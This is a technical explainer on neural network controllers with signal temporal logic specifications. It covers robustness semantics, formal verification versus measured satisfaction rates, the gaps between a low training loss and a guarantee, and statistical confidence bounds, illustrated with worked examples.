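# Neural network controllers with temporal logic specifications: satisfaction rates and formal verification

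## The closed loop, the specification and two kinds of claim

A neural network controller is a neural network that takes in measurements of a physical system and computes the next command, such as an acceleration or a steering angle. Researchers have built such controllers for cars, ships, robots and aircraft collision avoidance. A temporal logic specification is an exact statement of what the system must do over time, for example "reach the goal within 10 seconds and never hit the obstacle".

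Engineers have two ways to support the statement that a controller meets its specification. They can run the system many times and report the satisfaction rate, which is the share of runs that met the specification. Or they can attempt formal verification, which is a proof that every run allowed by a mathematical model of the system meets it. These methods support different claims, and both claims need some definitions to be stated precisely.

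### Plant, controller and closed loop

The plant is the physical system under control, or the mathematical model of it. Its state is a list of numbers that describes its condition at one moment, such as position and speed. The controller reads the state and acts, the state changes, and the controller reads the new state. Plant and controller together form the closed loop. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, write it as a pair of equations:

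s(k+1) = f(s(k), u(k)),  u(k) = η(s(k))

Here k counts time steps, s is the state, u is the command, f is the plant and η is the neural network. Given the initial state s(0), the equations determine every later state. The sequence s(0), s(1), ..., s(K) is the trajectory from that initial state. K is the horizon, the length of time over which the specification applies. The initial set is the set of initial states for which the specification must hold.

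Real plants move continuously, while a digital controller usually acts at intervals. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks from a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify such closed loops. In the cruise control benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the acceleration of a car that follows another car, and updates it every 0.1 seconds. After the lead car brakes suddenly, the gap must stay at or above a safe distance, 10 plus 1.4 times the follower's speed, for the next 5 seconds. The initial set is a box in which the lead car's position is between 90 and 110, the follower's is between 10 and 11, and both speeds lie in narrow ranges. In another benchmark, a model car has to reach a small target region within 10 seconds while a small bounded error disturbs its acceleration. Because of this error, one initial state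 has many possible trajectories, and a proof has to cover all of them.

The choice of model matters even before a neural network is involved. Hashemi and colleagues convert continuous dynamics into time steps, and they note that their results then hold for the stepped approximation; behaviour between the steps needs a separate error analysis. One of the tools in the competition, immrax, treats the controller as if it acted continuously rather than at intervals, so strictly it analyses a slightly different closed loop from the one in the benchmark.

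### Signal temporal logic

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 to verify computer programs. Its formulas combine true-or-false propositions with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". LTL can express that a robot eventually reaches the goal, but not that it does so within 10 seconds, because the logic covers the order of events and not the time between them. It also cannot directly express a speed or a distance. *Neural Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Encoder-Decoder Structured Networks* (Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason control engineers use LTL mainly for high-level planning.

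Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced signal temporal logic (STL) to fill both gaps. STL adds time limits to the operators and replaces the propositions with inequalities over real-valued signals. A later article by Maler and Ničković gives a typical requirement from circuit design. The absolute value of a signal x must always stay below 6, and whenever a trigger rises, the absolute value must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

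The smallest STL formula is a predicate, an inequality μ(s) ≥ 0 for some function μ of the state. To keep a robot out of a round obstacle, for instance, μ can be the distance to the obstacle's centre minus its radius. Larger formulas combine smaller ones:

φ ::= μ(s) ≥ 0 | not φ | φ₁ and φ₂ | φ₁ or φ₂ | always[a,b] φ | eventually[a,b] φ | φ₁ until[a,b] φ₂

The interval [a,b] is measured from the time at which the formula is evaluated, so nested intervals add up. They determine the horizon, which is how long a trajectory must be to decide whether it satisfies the formula. A predicate needs only the current state. "And" and "or" need the longer of their two parts' horizons, and "always" and "eventually" add b time units to the horizon of the formula inside them. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) gives the example "always[0,20] eventually[1,6]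 φ₁, and eventually[2,25] φ₂". The left part needs 20 + 6 = 26 time units and the right part needs 25, so the horizon is 26, and a simulation that stops at 25 may be too short to decide whether the formula holds.

### Robustness

A yes/no verdict doesn't show how close a trajectory came to failing. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, compare two signals that both meet the requirement "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One meets it comfortably, but the other meets it so narrowly that a little noise makes it fail. They therefore define a robustness degree, the largest disturbance a signal can tolerate before the verdict changes.

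That quantity is hard to compute directly, so researchers use rules that follow the structure of the formula and need only minimum and maximum operations. The rules below are for time steps, and ρ(φ, k) is the robustness of formula φ at step k.

| Formula | It holds at step k when | Robustness ρ at step k |
|---|---|---|
| μ(s) ≥ 0 | μ(s(k)) ≥ 0 | μ(s(k)) |
| x ≤ c | x(k) ≤ c | c − x(k) |
| not φ | φ does not hold | −ρ(φ, k) |
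| φ₁ and φ₂ | both hold | min of ρ(φ₁, k) and ρ(φ₂, k) |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | at least one holds | max of ρ(φ₁, k) and ρ(φ₂, k) |
| always[a,b] φ | φ holds at every step from k+a to k+b | min of ρ(φ, k′) over those steps |
| eventually[a,b] φ | φ holds at some step from k+a to k+b | max of ρ(φ, k′) over those steps |
| φ₁ until[a,b] φ₂ | φ₂ holds at some step k′ from k+a to k+b, and φ₁ holds at every step from k up to k′ | max over k′ of the smaller of ρ(φ₂, k′) and the lowest ρ(φ₁, k″) for k″ from k up to k′ |

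An "always" requirement is scored by its minimum over time, and an "eventually" requirement by its maximum. Because minimum and maximum are awkward for gradient-based training, many training methods use smoothed versions, which give slightly different values. Definitions of "φ₁ until φ₂" differ on whether φ₁ must hold at the step where φ₂ becomes true.

Fainekos and Pappas prove that a trajectory with positive robustness satisfies the specification and one with negative robustness violates it. Zero robustness is inconclusive because the trajectory is then on a boundary, which the specification may or may not allow.

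The size of the robustness value is never larger than the true margin, but it can be smaller. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and must always lie in (−1, 2) or in (−2, 1). Each interval alone leaves a margin of 1, so the rules return 1. Together the intervals cover everything between −2 and 2, so the true margin is 2. The robustness value also measures margins only in value, not in time. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, Donzé and Maler (2010) show a signal that meets its deadline at the last moment and has the same robustness as one that meets it for most of the allowed interval. They therefore propose a separate time robustness.

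### A worked example

An example plant has a single number x as its state and follows x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), with the controller u = −0.5x. The initial set is [0, 1], and the specification is "always x ≤ 1.2 and eventually x ≤ 0.2, within steps 0 to 5". The controller is a linear rule instead of a neural network so that readers can check every step by hand. Starting from x = 1, the closed loop halves the state at each step.

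| Step k | State x(k) | 1.2 − x(k) | 0.2 − x(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1.075 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 1.1375 | 0.1375 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 1.16875 | 0.16875 |

The "always" part takes the smallest value in the third column, 0.2. The "eventually" part takes the largest value in the last column, 0.16875. "And" takes the smaller of the two, so the robustness is 0.16875. Any other sequence of states that differs from this one by less than 0.16875 at every step also satisfies the formula.

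In this simple case, the same arithmetic extends from one trajectory to all of them. From any initial state x(0) in [0, 1], the "always" part has robustness 1.2 − x(0), which is at least 0.2. The "eventually" part has robustness 0.2 − x(0)/32, which is at most 0.2. The robustness of the whole formula is therefore 0.2 − x(0)/32, and its lowest value over the initial set is the 0.16875 found above. Because this value is positive, the specification holds for all of these infinitely many trajectories, which no number of simulations could prove. With a neural network in the loop there is usually no such short formula, and computing or bounding the lowest value is the hard part of verification.

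### The universal claim and the probabilistic claim

The algebra above establishes a universal claim. Papers on training usually report evidence for a probabilistic one.

| | Universal claim | Probabilistic claim |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | For every initial state in the initial set, the robustness of the trajectory is positive. | An initial state from a named distribution over the initial set gives a satisfying trajectory with probability at least p. |
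| What one has to fix | plant, controller, formula, initial set | the same, plus the distribution and p |
| What refutes it | one violating initial state | a set of violating initial states with total probability above 1 − p |

Hashemi and colleagues define verification as proof of the universal claim. Donzé and Maler point out that each trajectory either satisfies the formula or does not, so in this setting a probability of success only makes sense for a set of trajectories. The satisfaction rate from a test estimates that probability, and it needs a confidence bound before it supports a particular p.

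The universal claim implies the probabilistic one. If no initial state in the set violates the formula, the probability of satisfaction is 1 under any distribution over the set.

The reverse does not hold. Suppose the deadline in the example is shortened, so that x ≤ 0.2 has to happen within steps 0 to 2. The state at step 2 is x(0)/4, so every initial state above 0.8 now violates the specification. The probability of satisfaction is 0.8 under a uniform distribution on [0, 1] and 0.6 under a uniform distribution on [0.5, 1]. Under a uniform distribution on [0, 0.8] it is 1, although every initial state between 0.8 and 1 still fails. The closed loop is the same in all three cases, so a satisfaction rate gives very little information without the distribution of initial states.

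Even when the initial distribution covers the whole initial set, p can equal 1 although a violation exists. Suppose the requirement is strict, "eventually x < 0.25 within steps 0 to 2". Only x(0) = 1 fails, because it reaches exactly 0.25. A uniform distribution gives that single point probability zero. The failure is marginal, with robustness 0, but a controller that switches between commands can fail by a larger margin. If the command were 0.5 when x is exactly 1, and −0.5x otherwise, the state would jump from 1 to 1.5 and exceed the limit of 1.2 by 0.3, again with probability zero.

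Standard neural networks are continuous functions, so if the plant is continuous too, a violation with negative robustness cannot occur at a single isolated initial state. Neighbouring initial states fail as well. The more common practical problem is a network that behaves well over most of the initial set but badly on a narrow band of states, which gives it a small, positive probability of failure under a uniform distribution. But a state with zero probability under that distribution can still occur in practice. For example, a robot that starts every working day from its charging station begins in a single state, and a uniform distribution over the floor gives that state probability zero.

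Meng and Fan (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control*, pose their problem as a universal claim: the trajectory from every state in the initial set must satisfy the formula. But they train the network to maximise expected robustness under a uniform distribution over that set, capping the credit for easy trajectories. Hashimoto and colleagues also maximise expected robustness. Positive expected robustness is weaker than either claim in the table. In the worked example, with the two-step deadline and a uniform distribution on [0, 1], expected robustness is 0.2 − 0.5/4 = 0.075, which is positive even though one initial state in five violates the specification.

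### Verified, falsified or unknown

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove the universal claim. It can give three answers. "Verified" means it has proved the claim for the model. "Falsified" means it has found a violation, normally with an initial state that reproduces it. "Unknown" covers everything else, including running out of time or memory.

A verifier is sound if it never answers "verified" when the model contains a violation, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound.

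The method of Hashemi and colleagues shows how these properties arise. They express the whole calculation, from initial state to robustness, as one large neural network. An analysis tool then computes a set Y that must contain every robustness value reachable from the initial set. If the lowest value in Y is positive, the claim is proved. In the worked example, the true range of robustness is 0.16875 to 0.2. A tool that computed the looser range 0.1 to 0.25 would still prove the claim. A tool that computed −0.05 to 0.3 would also be sound, but it would have to return "unknown", because the negative values might come from the loose calculation rather than from a real trajectory. The tool can compute the range exactly when the controller uses ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, and the plant is linear or itself a ReLU network. Hashemi and colleagues describe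 the method in that case as sound and complete.

Testing fits into the same scheme. One violating run is enough to answer "falsified", but if ten thousand runs all satisfy the specification, the answer for the universal claim is still "unknown", even though the measured satisfaction rate is 100%.

A "falsified" result also needs some checking, because simulators round numbers and approximate continuous motion. Sasaki and colleagues report that one tool, CORA, starts with random simulations and, if a run violates the specification, repeats that run with set-based analysis, since "simulations are not sound". The annual competition for tools that verify neural networks without a plant has rules for the same difficulty. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the scoring as 10 points for a correct proof or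 counterexample, 0 for "unknown" and minus 150 for a wrong answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it.

Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another correctly refuted a slightly relaxed version of it. Since 2026, the input has to meet the specification exactly. If the network's output falls short by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers do not count the result as evidence against a rival's proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that results in borderline cases can still change with the software that runs the network, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not use.

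## Training on a temporal logic loss, and why a low loss is no guarantee

Engineers train a neural network by choosing a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly, and changing the network's weights in small steps to reduce it. Each step uses the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Robustness is a natural basis for the loss because it falls as a trajectory comes closer to violating the specification. The 2023 method of Meng and Fan is a useful example. Later work changed many parts of this method but often kept its training loop.

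### Meng and Fan's training loop

The controller is a plain network with three layers of 256 units. It reads the current state and outputs a whole sequence of commands, one for each of the next 10 to 25 time steps. Training repeats four operations:

1. Take initial states from a training set of 50,000, sampled uniformly from the initial set.
2. Roll out a trajectory from each one, by applying the network's commands to the model of the plant.
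3. Compute a smoothed robustness ρ̃ for each trajectory.
4. Compute the loss below and adjust the weights to reduce it.

loss = average over the sampled states of max(0, γ − ρ̃)

The threshold γ is 0.5, so a trajectory with robustness 0.7 adds nothing to the sum, one with 0.3 adds 0.2, and one with −0.1 adds 0.6. Each training step therefore depends only on trajectories that fail the specification or satisfy it by less than γ. The threshold should be positive, because with γ = 0 a trajectory stops contributing to the loss as soon as it barely satisfies the formula. In a traffic task, the controller trained with γ = 0 did clearly worse on new states.

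The gradient has to pass backwards through the robustness rules, the plant and the network, so each needs usable derivatives. Some of Meng and Fan's plants have states that jump, such as a battery level that resets when the robot reaches a charging station. For training, they replace the jump with a steep but smooth blend of the two modes. They also smooth the minimum and maximum operations in the robustness rules.

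Training takes 2 to 12 hours on one graphics processor, but the finished controller then needs only a quick pass through the network at each step. Classical planners solve a new optimisation problem for every state, and Meng and Fan measured them to be 10 to 100 times slower.

In many tasks the controller should also be fast or efficient, so the full training objective is a weighted sum, L_perf + λ·L_STL. L_STL is the loss above, L_perf is often the average distance to the goal, and the designer picks the weight λ. Meng and Fan state that the temporal logic term "cannot guarantee the learned policy always satisfy the STL requirement", and they rely on the high satisfaction rates they measured. They name three causes of failure: local minima, the approximation of robustness, and generalisation error, the difference between performance on the training states and on new ones.

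### How smoothing changes the robustness value

The derivative of a maximum depends only on its largest entry. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) warns that nested minima and maxima can therefore leave many gradients at zero. Meng and Fan use the log-sum-exp function instead. For m values a₁ to a_m it is

smax(a₁, ..., a_m) = (1/k) · ln(exp(k·a₁) + ... + exp(k·a_m))

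and the smoothed minimum is smin(a₁, ..., a_m) = −smax(−a₁, ..., −a_m). Here k is a smoothing constant, unrelated to the step counter k used earlier. Meng and Fan set it to 500.

If a is the largest of the m values, the sum inside the logarithm is between exp(k·a) and m·exp(k·a). Taking logarithms and dividing by k shows that smax lies between a and a + ln(m)/k. The error is largest when all m values are equal, where it is ln(m)/k. For a window of 51 time steps and k = 500, the error is at most ln(51)/500, or about 0.008. The smoothed minimum lies below the true minimum by at most the same amount.

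The direction of the smoothing error depends on the operator. "Always" takes a minimum, so smoothing makes a trajectory look slightly worse than it is, which errs on the safe side. "Eventually" takes a maximum, so smoothing makes a trajectory look better than it is. Suppose a robot waits for all 51 steps at a point 0.005 outside its goal region. The exact robustness of "eventually reach the goal" is −0.005, but the smoothed value is about +0.003, which wrongly indicates that the robot reached the goal.

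Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, remove this defect with a different smoothed maximum. It is an average of the values, with each value a weighted in proportion to exp(k·a), so it cannot exceed the true maximum. They keep log-sum-exp for the minimum, which it never overestimates, and prove that a trajectory with positive smoothed robustness satisfies the formula. They call such a measure sound. Soundness here concerns the score of a single trajectory, whereas a sound verifier makes no false claim about the whole initial set.

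The table compares the two versions on the worked example from the previous section, with the linear controller and x(0) = 1. The smoothing constant is only 10, to make the differences visible.

| Part of the formula | Exact | Log-sum-exp throughout | Gilpin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| always x ≤ 1.2 | 0.200 | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| eventually x ≤ 0.2 | 0.169 | 0.250 | 0.129 |

With k = 500, all of these values agree with the exact ones to at least six decimals.

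"Until" formulas are more vulnerable to overestimation by log-sum-exp. The robustness of "φ₁ until φ₂" is a maximum over all the moments at which φ₂ could become true. *SparseMax-dSTL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these moments can tie. In its example, a robot arm must stay out of a zone until it has picked up a part. If the arm briefly enters the zone too early, every later moment at which it holds the part has the same slightly negative value. Log-sum-exp can then overestimate the maximum by as much as ln(m)/k. In the paper's simulations of a wheeled robot and a seven-joint arm, log-sum-exp robustness was positive on a violating trajectory. When a trajectory optimisation for the wheeled robot required log-sum-exp robustness to be non-negative, the optimiser returned a trajectory that violated the specification.

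One repair is to subtract the largest possible error from the smoothed maximum. This makes the value sound, but Damera and colleagues find that it weakens the gradient on long tasks. As the arm's task grew from 10 to 80 seconds, the share of an operator's gradient that falls on the violating time steps dropped from 0.22 to 0.04, because more harmless time steps received part of the gradient. The researchers propose a smoothed maximum and minimum that give zero weight to time steps whose values are far enough from the extreme. With these operators, the share stayed at 1 and the value never exceeded the exact robustness. The experiments optimise commands for one fixed initial state, so they test the loss function, not a trained controller.

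Smoothing the robustness is a small problem in Meng and Fan's settings. Their windows have at most 26 time steps, so one operator adds an error of at most 0.007, which is small compared with their threshold of 0.5. The error stays small with a few nested operators. With k = 1, the error from one operator could reach about 3, and their controller met the traffic specification only about half the time.

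### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work improves the code that computes the loss. *STLCG++* (2025) evaluates the time steps of a formula in parallel. It also describes a common practice of starting with strong smoothing and reducing it during training, so that the last training updates use nearly exact robustness.

Another weakness is that programmers usually write the loss code by hand and can get it wrong. A misplaced time window, for example, would train the network on a slightly different specification. To address this, *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) defines the smoothed robustness and its derivative in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and generates the executable code from those definitions. The code covers the whole logic, including "until" and nested time windows, and accepts signals with irregular gaps between samples.

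One theorem shows that the derivative is correct whenever there is some smoothing. A second shows that, in the limit of no smoothing, positive robustness implies that the signal satisfies the formula and negative robustness implies that it does not. Training keeps some smoothing, so the second theorem does not guarantee that the sign is right. Because the smoothing uses log-sum-exp, a signal that violates the formula can still have a small positive robustness.

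The theorems also concern how a given signal is evaluated, not what training will produce. In the case study, a medical robot has 50 seconds to fetch medicine from a cabinet, spend 5 seconds at the patient's bedside and return to its dock, without touching the furniture or exceeding a speed limit. The optimiser adjusts the 50 sampled points of one path 500 times, after which the path satisfies the formula. The experiment has no controller and no set of initial states. If the same code trained a controller, designers could trust the loss for each sampled trajectory (apart from smoothing), but they would know nothing more about the initial states they had not sampled. Chevallier and colleagues also point out that the same motion can satisfy or violate a formula depending on when it is sampled.

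Other methods restrict which formulas can be used. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) converts the formula into control barrier functions, which limit the commands so that the state stays in an allowed region. Its smoothed robustness is positive exactly when the formula holds, but the formula cannot contain "until", "or" or nested temporal operators.

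Reinforcement learning, in which the network learns from rewards for its trials, is the main alternative to gradients through a model of the plant. *TGPO* (2025) uses it for tasks on systems ranging from a moving point to a four-legged robot with 29 state variables, and includes Meng and Fan's method among its baselines. Each baseline gets ten attempts per initial state, and only the trajectory with the highest robustness counts. Gradients through the plant also remain in use. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) describes combining smoothed robustness with a differentiable plant to get gradients for the policy's actions.

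### Gaps between the loss and the specification

None of these changes closes the gap between a low loss and the universal claim, because the gap has several independent causes.

**Finite samples.** A finite training set can't cover every state in an infinite initial set, and even 50,000 samples are sparse when the state has many components. In Meng and Fan's robot arm task, the state consists of ten numbers, and a grid with only three values for each would have 59,049 points. Testing the controller on new samples can also miss violations. In the traffic task, a controller trained on 200 states did much better on those states than on new ones, and with 50,000 training states the difference disappeared. This shows that average performance on the larger training set carries over to new states from the same distribution, but a narrow violating region can still lie between the points of both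 sets.

When training maximizes plain expected robustness, good results on easy states can cancel violations elsewhere, as in the earlier example with the two-step deadline. Meng and Fan's threshold prevents this cancellation, because no trajectory can contribute less than zero to the loss. However, averaging can still make the loss from rare violations very small. With γ = 0.5, a controller with robustness 0.4999 from every initial state has a loss of 0.0001. A controller with robustness −0.5 from one initial state in 10,000 and at least 0.5 from all the others has the same loss, but only the first controller satisfies the specification from every initial state.

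Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Learning based Policy Optimization for Temporal Logic Tasks*, therefore start from the lowest robustness over the whole initial set. They consider it too computationally demanding to ensure that this value is positive, so they use the lowest value over a sampled set of initial states instead. This removes the dilution but still depends on the samples, and they note that a controller trained this way may still violate the specification from some initial states. A further step is to search deliberately for bad initial states, which can then be used in training.

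Minimising a weighted sum of a performance loss and a temporal logic loss allows the optimiser to trade violations for performance. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle with clearance d, each extra metre of clearance adds 1 to the performance loss, and the temporal logic loss is max(0, 0.5 − d), weighted by λ. For clearances below 0.5, the total is d + λ(0.5 − d). With λ = 2, the total is lowest at a clearance of 0.5, as intended. With λ = 0.8, it keeps falling as the clearance shrinks, so the best controller under this loss drives through the obstacle. A better optimiser would not help, because the violation lowers the total loss. In a real task, nobody knows in advance how large λ must be to prevent this.

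**Local optima.** Gradient steps stop where no small change of the weights reduces the loss, even though a much better network may exist elsewhere. For example, a trajectory may run through the middle of an obstacle. If moving it left is as good as moving it right, the gradient does not push it either way.

A related difficulty appears when training finds the best trajectories. Serizawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, compute the best path around one obstacle for three initial headings of a vehicle. The path passes on the right at 0° and 30° and on the left at 60°, so it jumps from one side to the other somewhere between 30° and 60°. A single network is a continuous function of its inputs, so as the heading changes, its trajectory will in general sweep across the obstacle instead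 of jumping, and some headings in between will lead to a collision. Good training can narrow this band of headings, but that also makes the band harder to find by random sampling.

Serizawa and colleagues group similar trajectories, train one controller for each group, and use another network to choose among the controllers. The control can therefore jump at the boundary between groups, which makes the closed loop discontinuous there. A failure at the boundary may then be limited to a set of initial states with zero probability, as in the switching example of the previous section.

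**Replanning.** Meng and Fan's loss scores the full sequence of commands the network predicts from one state. At deployment, the controller executes only the first command, reads the new state and predicts a new sequence. The resulting trajectory can differ from every trajectory the loss scored.

An artificial case shows how large the difference can be between executing a whole plan and replanning at every step. In the worked example, x starts in [0, 1], must never exceed 1.2 and must reach 0.2 or less by step 5. Suppose the network outputs the sequence 0, −x, 0, 0, 0 for every state x, so that the plan waits one step and then moves to zero. Each planned trajectory has robustness 0.2, so with γ = 0.1 the loss is exactly zero over the whole initial set. A controller that replans at every step executes only the first command of each plan, which is always 0. A trajectory that starts at x = 1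 therefore stays there, and its robustness is −0.8.

Meng and Fan deal with part of this problem. They note that "stay at A from 5 to 10" has to become "stay at A from 4 to 9" one time unit later, so they add timers to the state to let the network account for elapsed time. In the example, training with different amounts of remaining time would penalise the waiting plan once the deadline was one step away, but the loss would still score planned sequences. Meng and Fan also add a backup policy for deployment because they expect the trained controller to fail sometimes.

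Hashemi and colleagues avoid the mismatch in their 2024 method. Their network takes the current state and the time as input at every step during training, as it does in deployment. But the gradient has to pass through the plant and the network once per time step, and over hundreds of steps it tends to vanish or explode. They reduce this problem by freezing the network at randomly chosen steps in each training iteration, and report that training times fell from hours to minutes.

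### What a loss value can establish

A low loss still carries some information. Let ε be the true expected loss, meaning the average of max(0, γ − ρ̃) over the full distribution of initial states. Every initial state with ρ̃ ≤ 0 has a loss of at least γ, and no state has a negative loss. The expected loss is therefore at least γ times the probability of ρ̃ ≤ 0, which gives

P(ρ̃ ≤ 0) ≤ ε/γ

This is an instance of Markov's inequality. With γ = 0.5 and a true expected loss of 0.005, the probability of non-positive smoothed robustness is at most 1%. If smoothing overstates robustness by at most δ, and δ < γ, the same argument gives P(ρ ≤ 0) ≤ ε/(γ − δ) for exact robustness. With δ = 0.008, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.02%.

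The bound is usually loose. In the linear worked example with the two-step deadline, the robustness is 0.2 − x(0)/4. With γ = 0.1 and x(0) uniform on [0, 1], the expected loss is 0.045, so the bound is 0.45, but the true probability of violation is 0.2. The bound is too high mainly because states that satisfy the formula with a margin below γ also add to the loss.

An expected loss of exactly zero would support the universal claim if the loss is a continuous function of the initial state and the distribution has full support, meaning that every neighbourhood of every initial state has positive probability. If some initial state had a positive loss, then by continuity so would every state in some neighbourhood of it. That neighbourhood has positive probability, so the expected loss could not be zero. Hence ρ̃ is at least γ everywhere, and the exact robustness is at least γ − δ. This holds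 only for the trajectories on which the loss is computed, and the replanning example shows that those may not be the deployed ones. Plants that reset a timer or switch modes can break the continuity condition.

Similarly, in reinforcement learning, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) constructs rewards for which any policy that achieves the maximum cumulative reward of 1 satisfies the specification with probability 1. This guarantee requires the policy to achieve exactly the maximum, but a finite number of training runs can only estimate its reward.

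The same limit applies to ε, because training measures an average over samples, not the true expectation. With 50,000 samples and γ = 0.5, a single state with non-positive smoothed robustness would add at least 0.5/50,000 = 0.00001 to the average, so an average below 0.00001 still shows that every sampled state has positive smoothed robustness. Any claim about the other states needs a statistical argument, preferably based on samples not used in training.

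### The example controller

A small network shows how a violation can coexist with a training loss of exactly zero. It uses the same plant, specification and initial set as before, and adds three ReLU units to the linear controller:

u = −0.5x + 1000·[r(x − 0.600) − 2r(x − 0.601) + r(x − 0.602)],  with r(z) = max(0, z)

The bracket is zero up to x = 0.600, rises to 0.001 at x = 0.601, returns to zero at x = 0.602 and stays there. Multiplying it by 1000 gives a triangular spike of height 1 and width 0.002. Outside the spike, the closed loop still halves the state at each step.

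| Initial state x(0) | Next state x(1) | Robustness | Loss with γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6000 | 0.3000 | 0.181 | 0 |
| 0.6005 | 0.8003 | 0.150 | 0 |
| 0.6010 | 1.3005 | −0.1005 | 0.2005 |
| 0.6015 | 0.8008 | 0.150 | 0 |
| 0.6020 | 0.3010 | 0.181 | 0 |

The state jumps from 0.601 to 1.3005, which exceeds the limit of 1.2 by 0.1005. It then halves at each step and reaches the target region in time, so only the "always" part of the specification is violated.

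The loss is non-zero for initial states between about 0.6008 and 0.6012, a strip about 0.0004 wide. The violating states fill roughly the middle half of it. (Some other initial states re-enter the spike at a later step, and a few of those violate the specification as well. They add at most 0.000004 to the width and do not affect the rounded figures here.)

Suppose a designer trains with 1,000 initial states, sampled uniformly from [0, 1]. The probability that all of them miss the strip is 0.9996^1000, or about 0.67. When they do, every sampled trajectory has robustness above 0.1 and the training loss is exactly zero. The gradient is also zero, because a tiny change in the weights leaves every sampled robustness above the threshold. Further steps on these samples would change nothing, and the controller would appear perfectly trained to the designer.

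The true expected loss is about 0.00004, the area of a triangle with height 0.2005 and base 0.0004. The bound ε/γ gives a violation probability of at most 0.0004, and the actual value is about 0.0002. The bound is correct, but the designer does not know ε and observes only a loss of zero.

The spike's slope of 1000 was chosen deliberately to make the argument, and ordinary training would be unlikely to produce it on such an easy task. The example proves that a controller can have zero training loss and still violate its specification, but it provides no evidence about how often this happens in practice. A larger sample would also expose this particular spike, since about 20 of 50,000 uniform samples would fall in the strip. But a sample of a given size quickly becomes less likely to expose such a spike as the number of state variables grows. If the plant had a second state variable, and the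 loss were non-zero only when both variables lay in intervals 0.0004 wide, the probability that all 50,000 samples missed the region would be about 0.99.

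## Measuring a satisfaction rate and what the number supports

Engineers can use statistical model checking to support claims about initial states outside the training set. They simulate the system many times, count how often it meets a formal specification, and attach a statistical guarantee to the count. The guarantee supports only a claim about the probability that the system meets the specification. It doesn't depend on the network's size or structure, because engineers only check whether each run succeeded.

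### The procedure

1. Fix the controller. This includes the weights, the replanning scheme and any backup policy, since all of them affect the closed loop.
2. Name the probability distribution of the initial states and of every disturbance. Models often give only bounds for a disturbance, as in the model car benchmark described earlier. A rate needs a distribution within those bounds, and the engineer has to choose one.
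3. Choose the number of runs n in advance. Draw n new initial states and disturbances, independently of each other and of everything used in training.
4. Simulate each run over the full horizon and count the violations, k.
5. Report n, k, the distribution and a confidence interval.

A 95% confidence level describes the procedure, not any single result. If many engineers repeated the test with new random runs, at least 95% of them would get an interval containing the true probability. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) call this share the coverage, and they call a method sound only if its coverage reaches the stated level for every possible true probability, not just on average. A sound statistical method can therefore still occasionally give a wrong answer, unlike a sound verifier.

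The interval in most introductory textbooks fails this standard. For an observed rate p̂ over n runs, it is p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). After 100 runs without a violation, p̂ is 1 and the square root is zero, so the interval runs from 1 to 1, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be 1. Budde and colleagues found that many statistical model checking tools rely on approximations of this kind, or on sound methods that need far more runs than necessary.

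### What a clean test supports

Let q be the true probability that a run violates the specification. The probability that n independent runs all satisfy it is (1 − q)^n. This is very small when q is large, so a test with no violations is evidence against large values of q.

The Clopper-Pearson bound makes this exact. It rules out every q for which a result at least as good as the observed one has a probability below 5%. With no violations, the largest q that remains solves (1 − q)^n = 0.05. The lower bound on the satisfaction probability p = 1 − q is therefore

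p = 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 100 this gives 0.9705, and for n = 1,000 it gives 0.9970. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the upper bound on the failure probability q is roughly 3/n. Supporting a failure probability of at most one in a million therefore takes about 3 million runs without a violation.

With k violations, the upper bound on q solves

P(at most k violations in n runs) = 0.05

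where the number of violations follows a binomial distribution with n runs and probability q. A two-sided interval applies the same idea in both directions and allows 2.5% of error on each side. If 95 of 100 runs satisfy the specification, the two-sided interval goes from about 88.7% to 98.4%. A paper that reports "95%" from 100 runs has therefore not shown that the true value is above 90%.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound, which tools for statistical model checking often use under the name Okamoto bound. It subtracts a fixed margin from the observed rate:

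p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/0.05) / (2n))

| Clean runs | Clopper-Pearson lower bound | Hoeffding lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9705 | 0.878 |
| 1,000 | 0.9970 | 0.961 |
| 10,000 | 0.9997 | 0.988 |
| 100,000 | 0.99997 | 0.996 |

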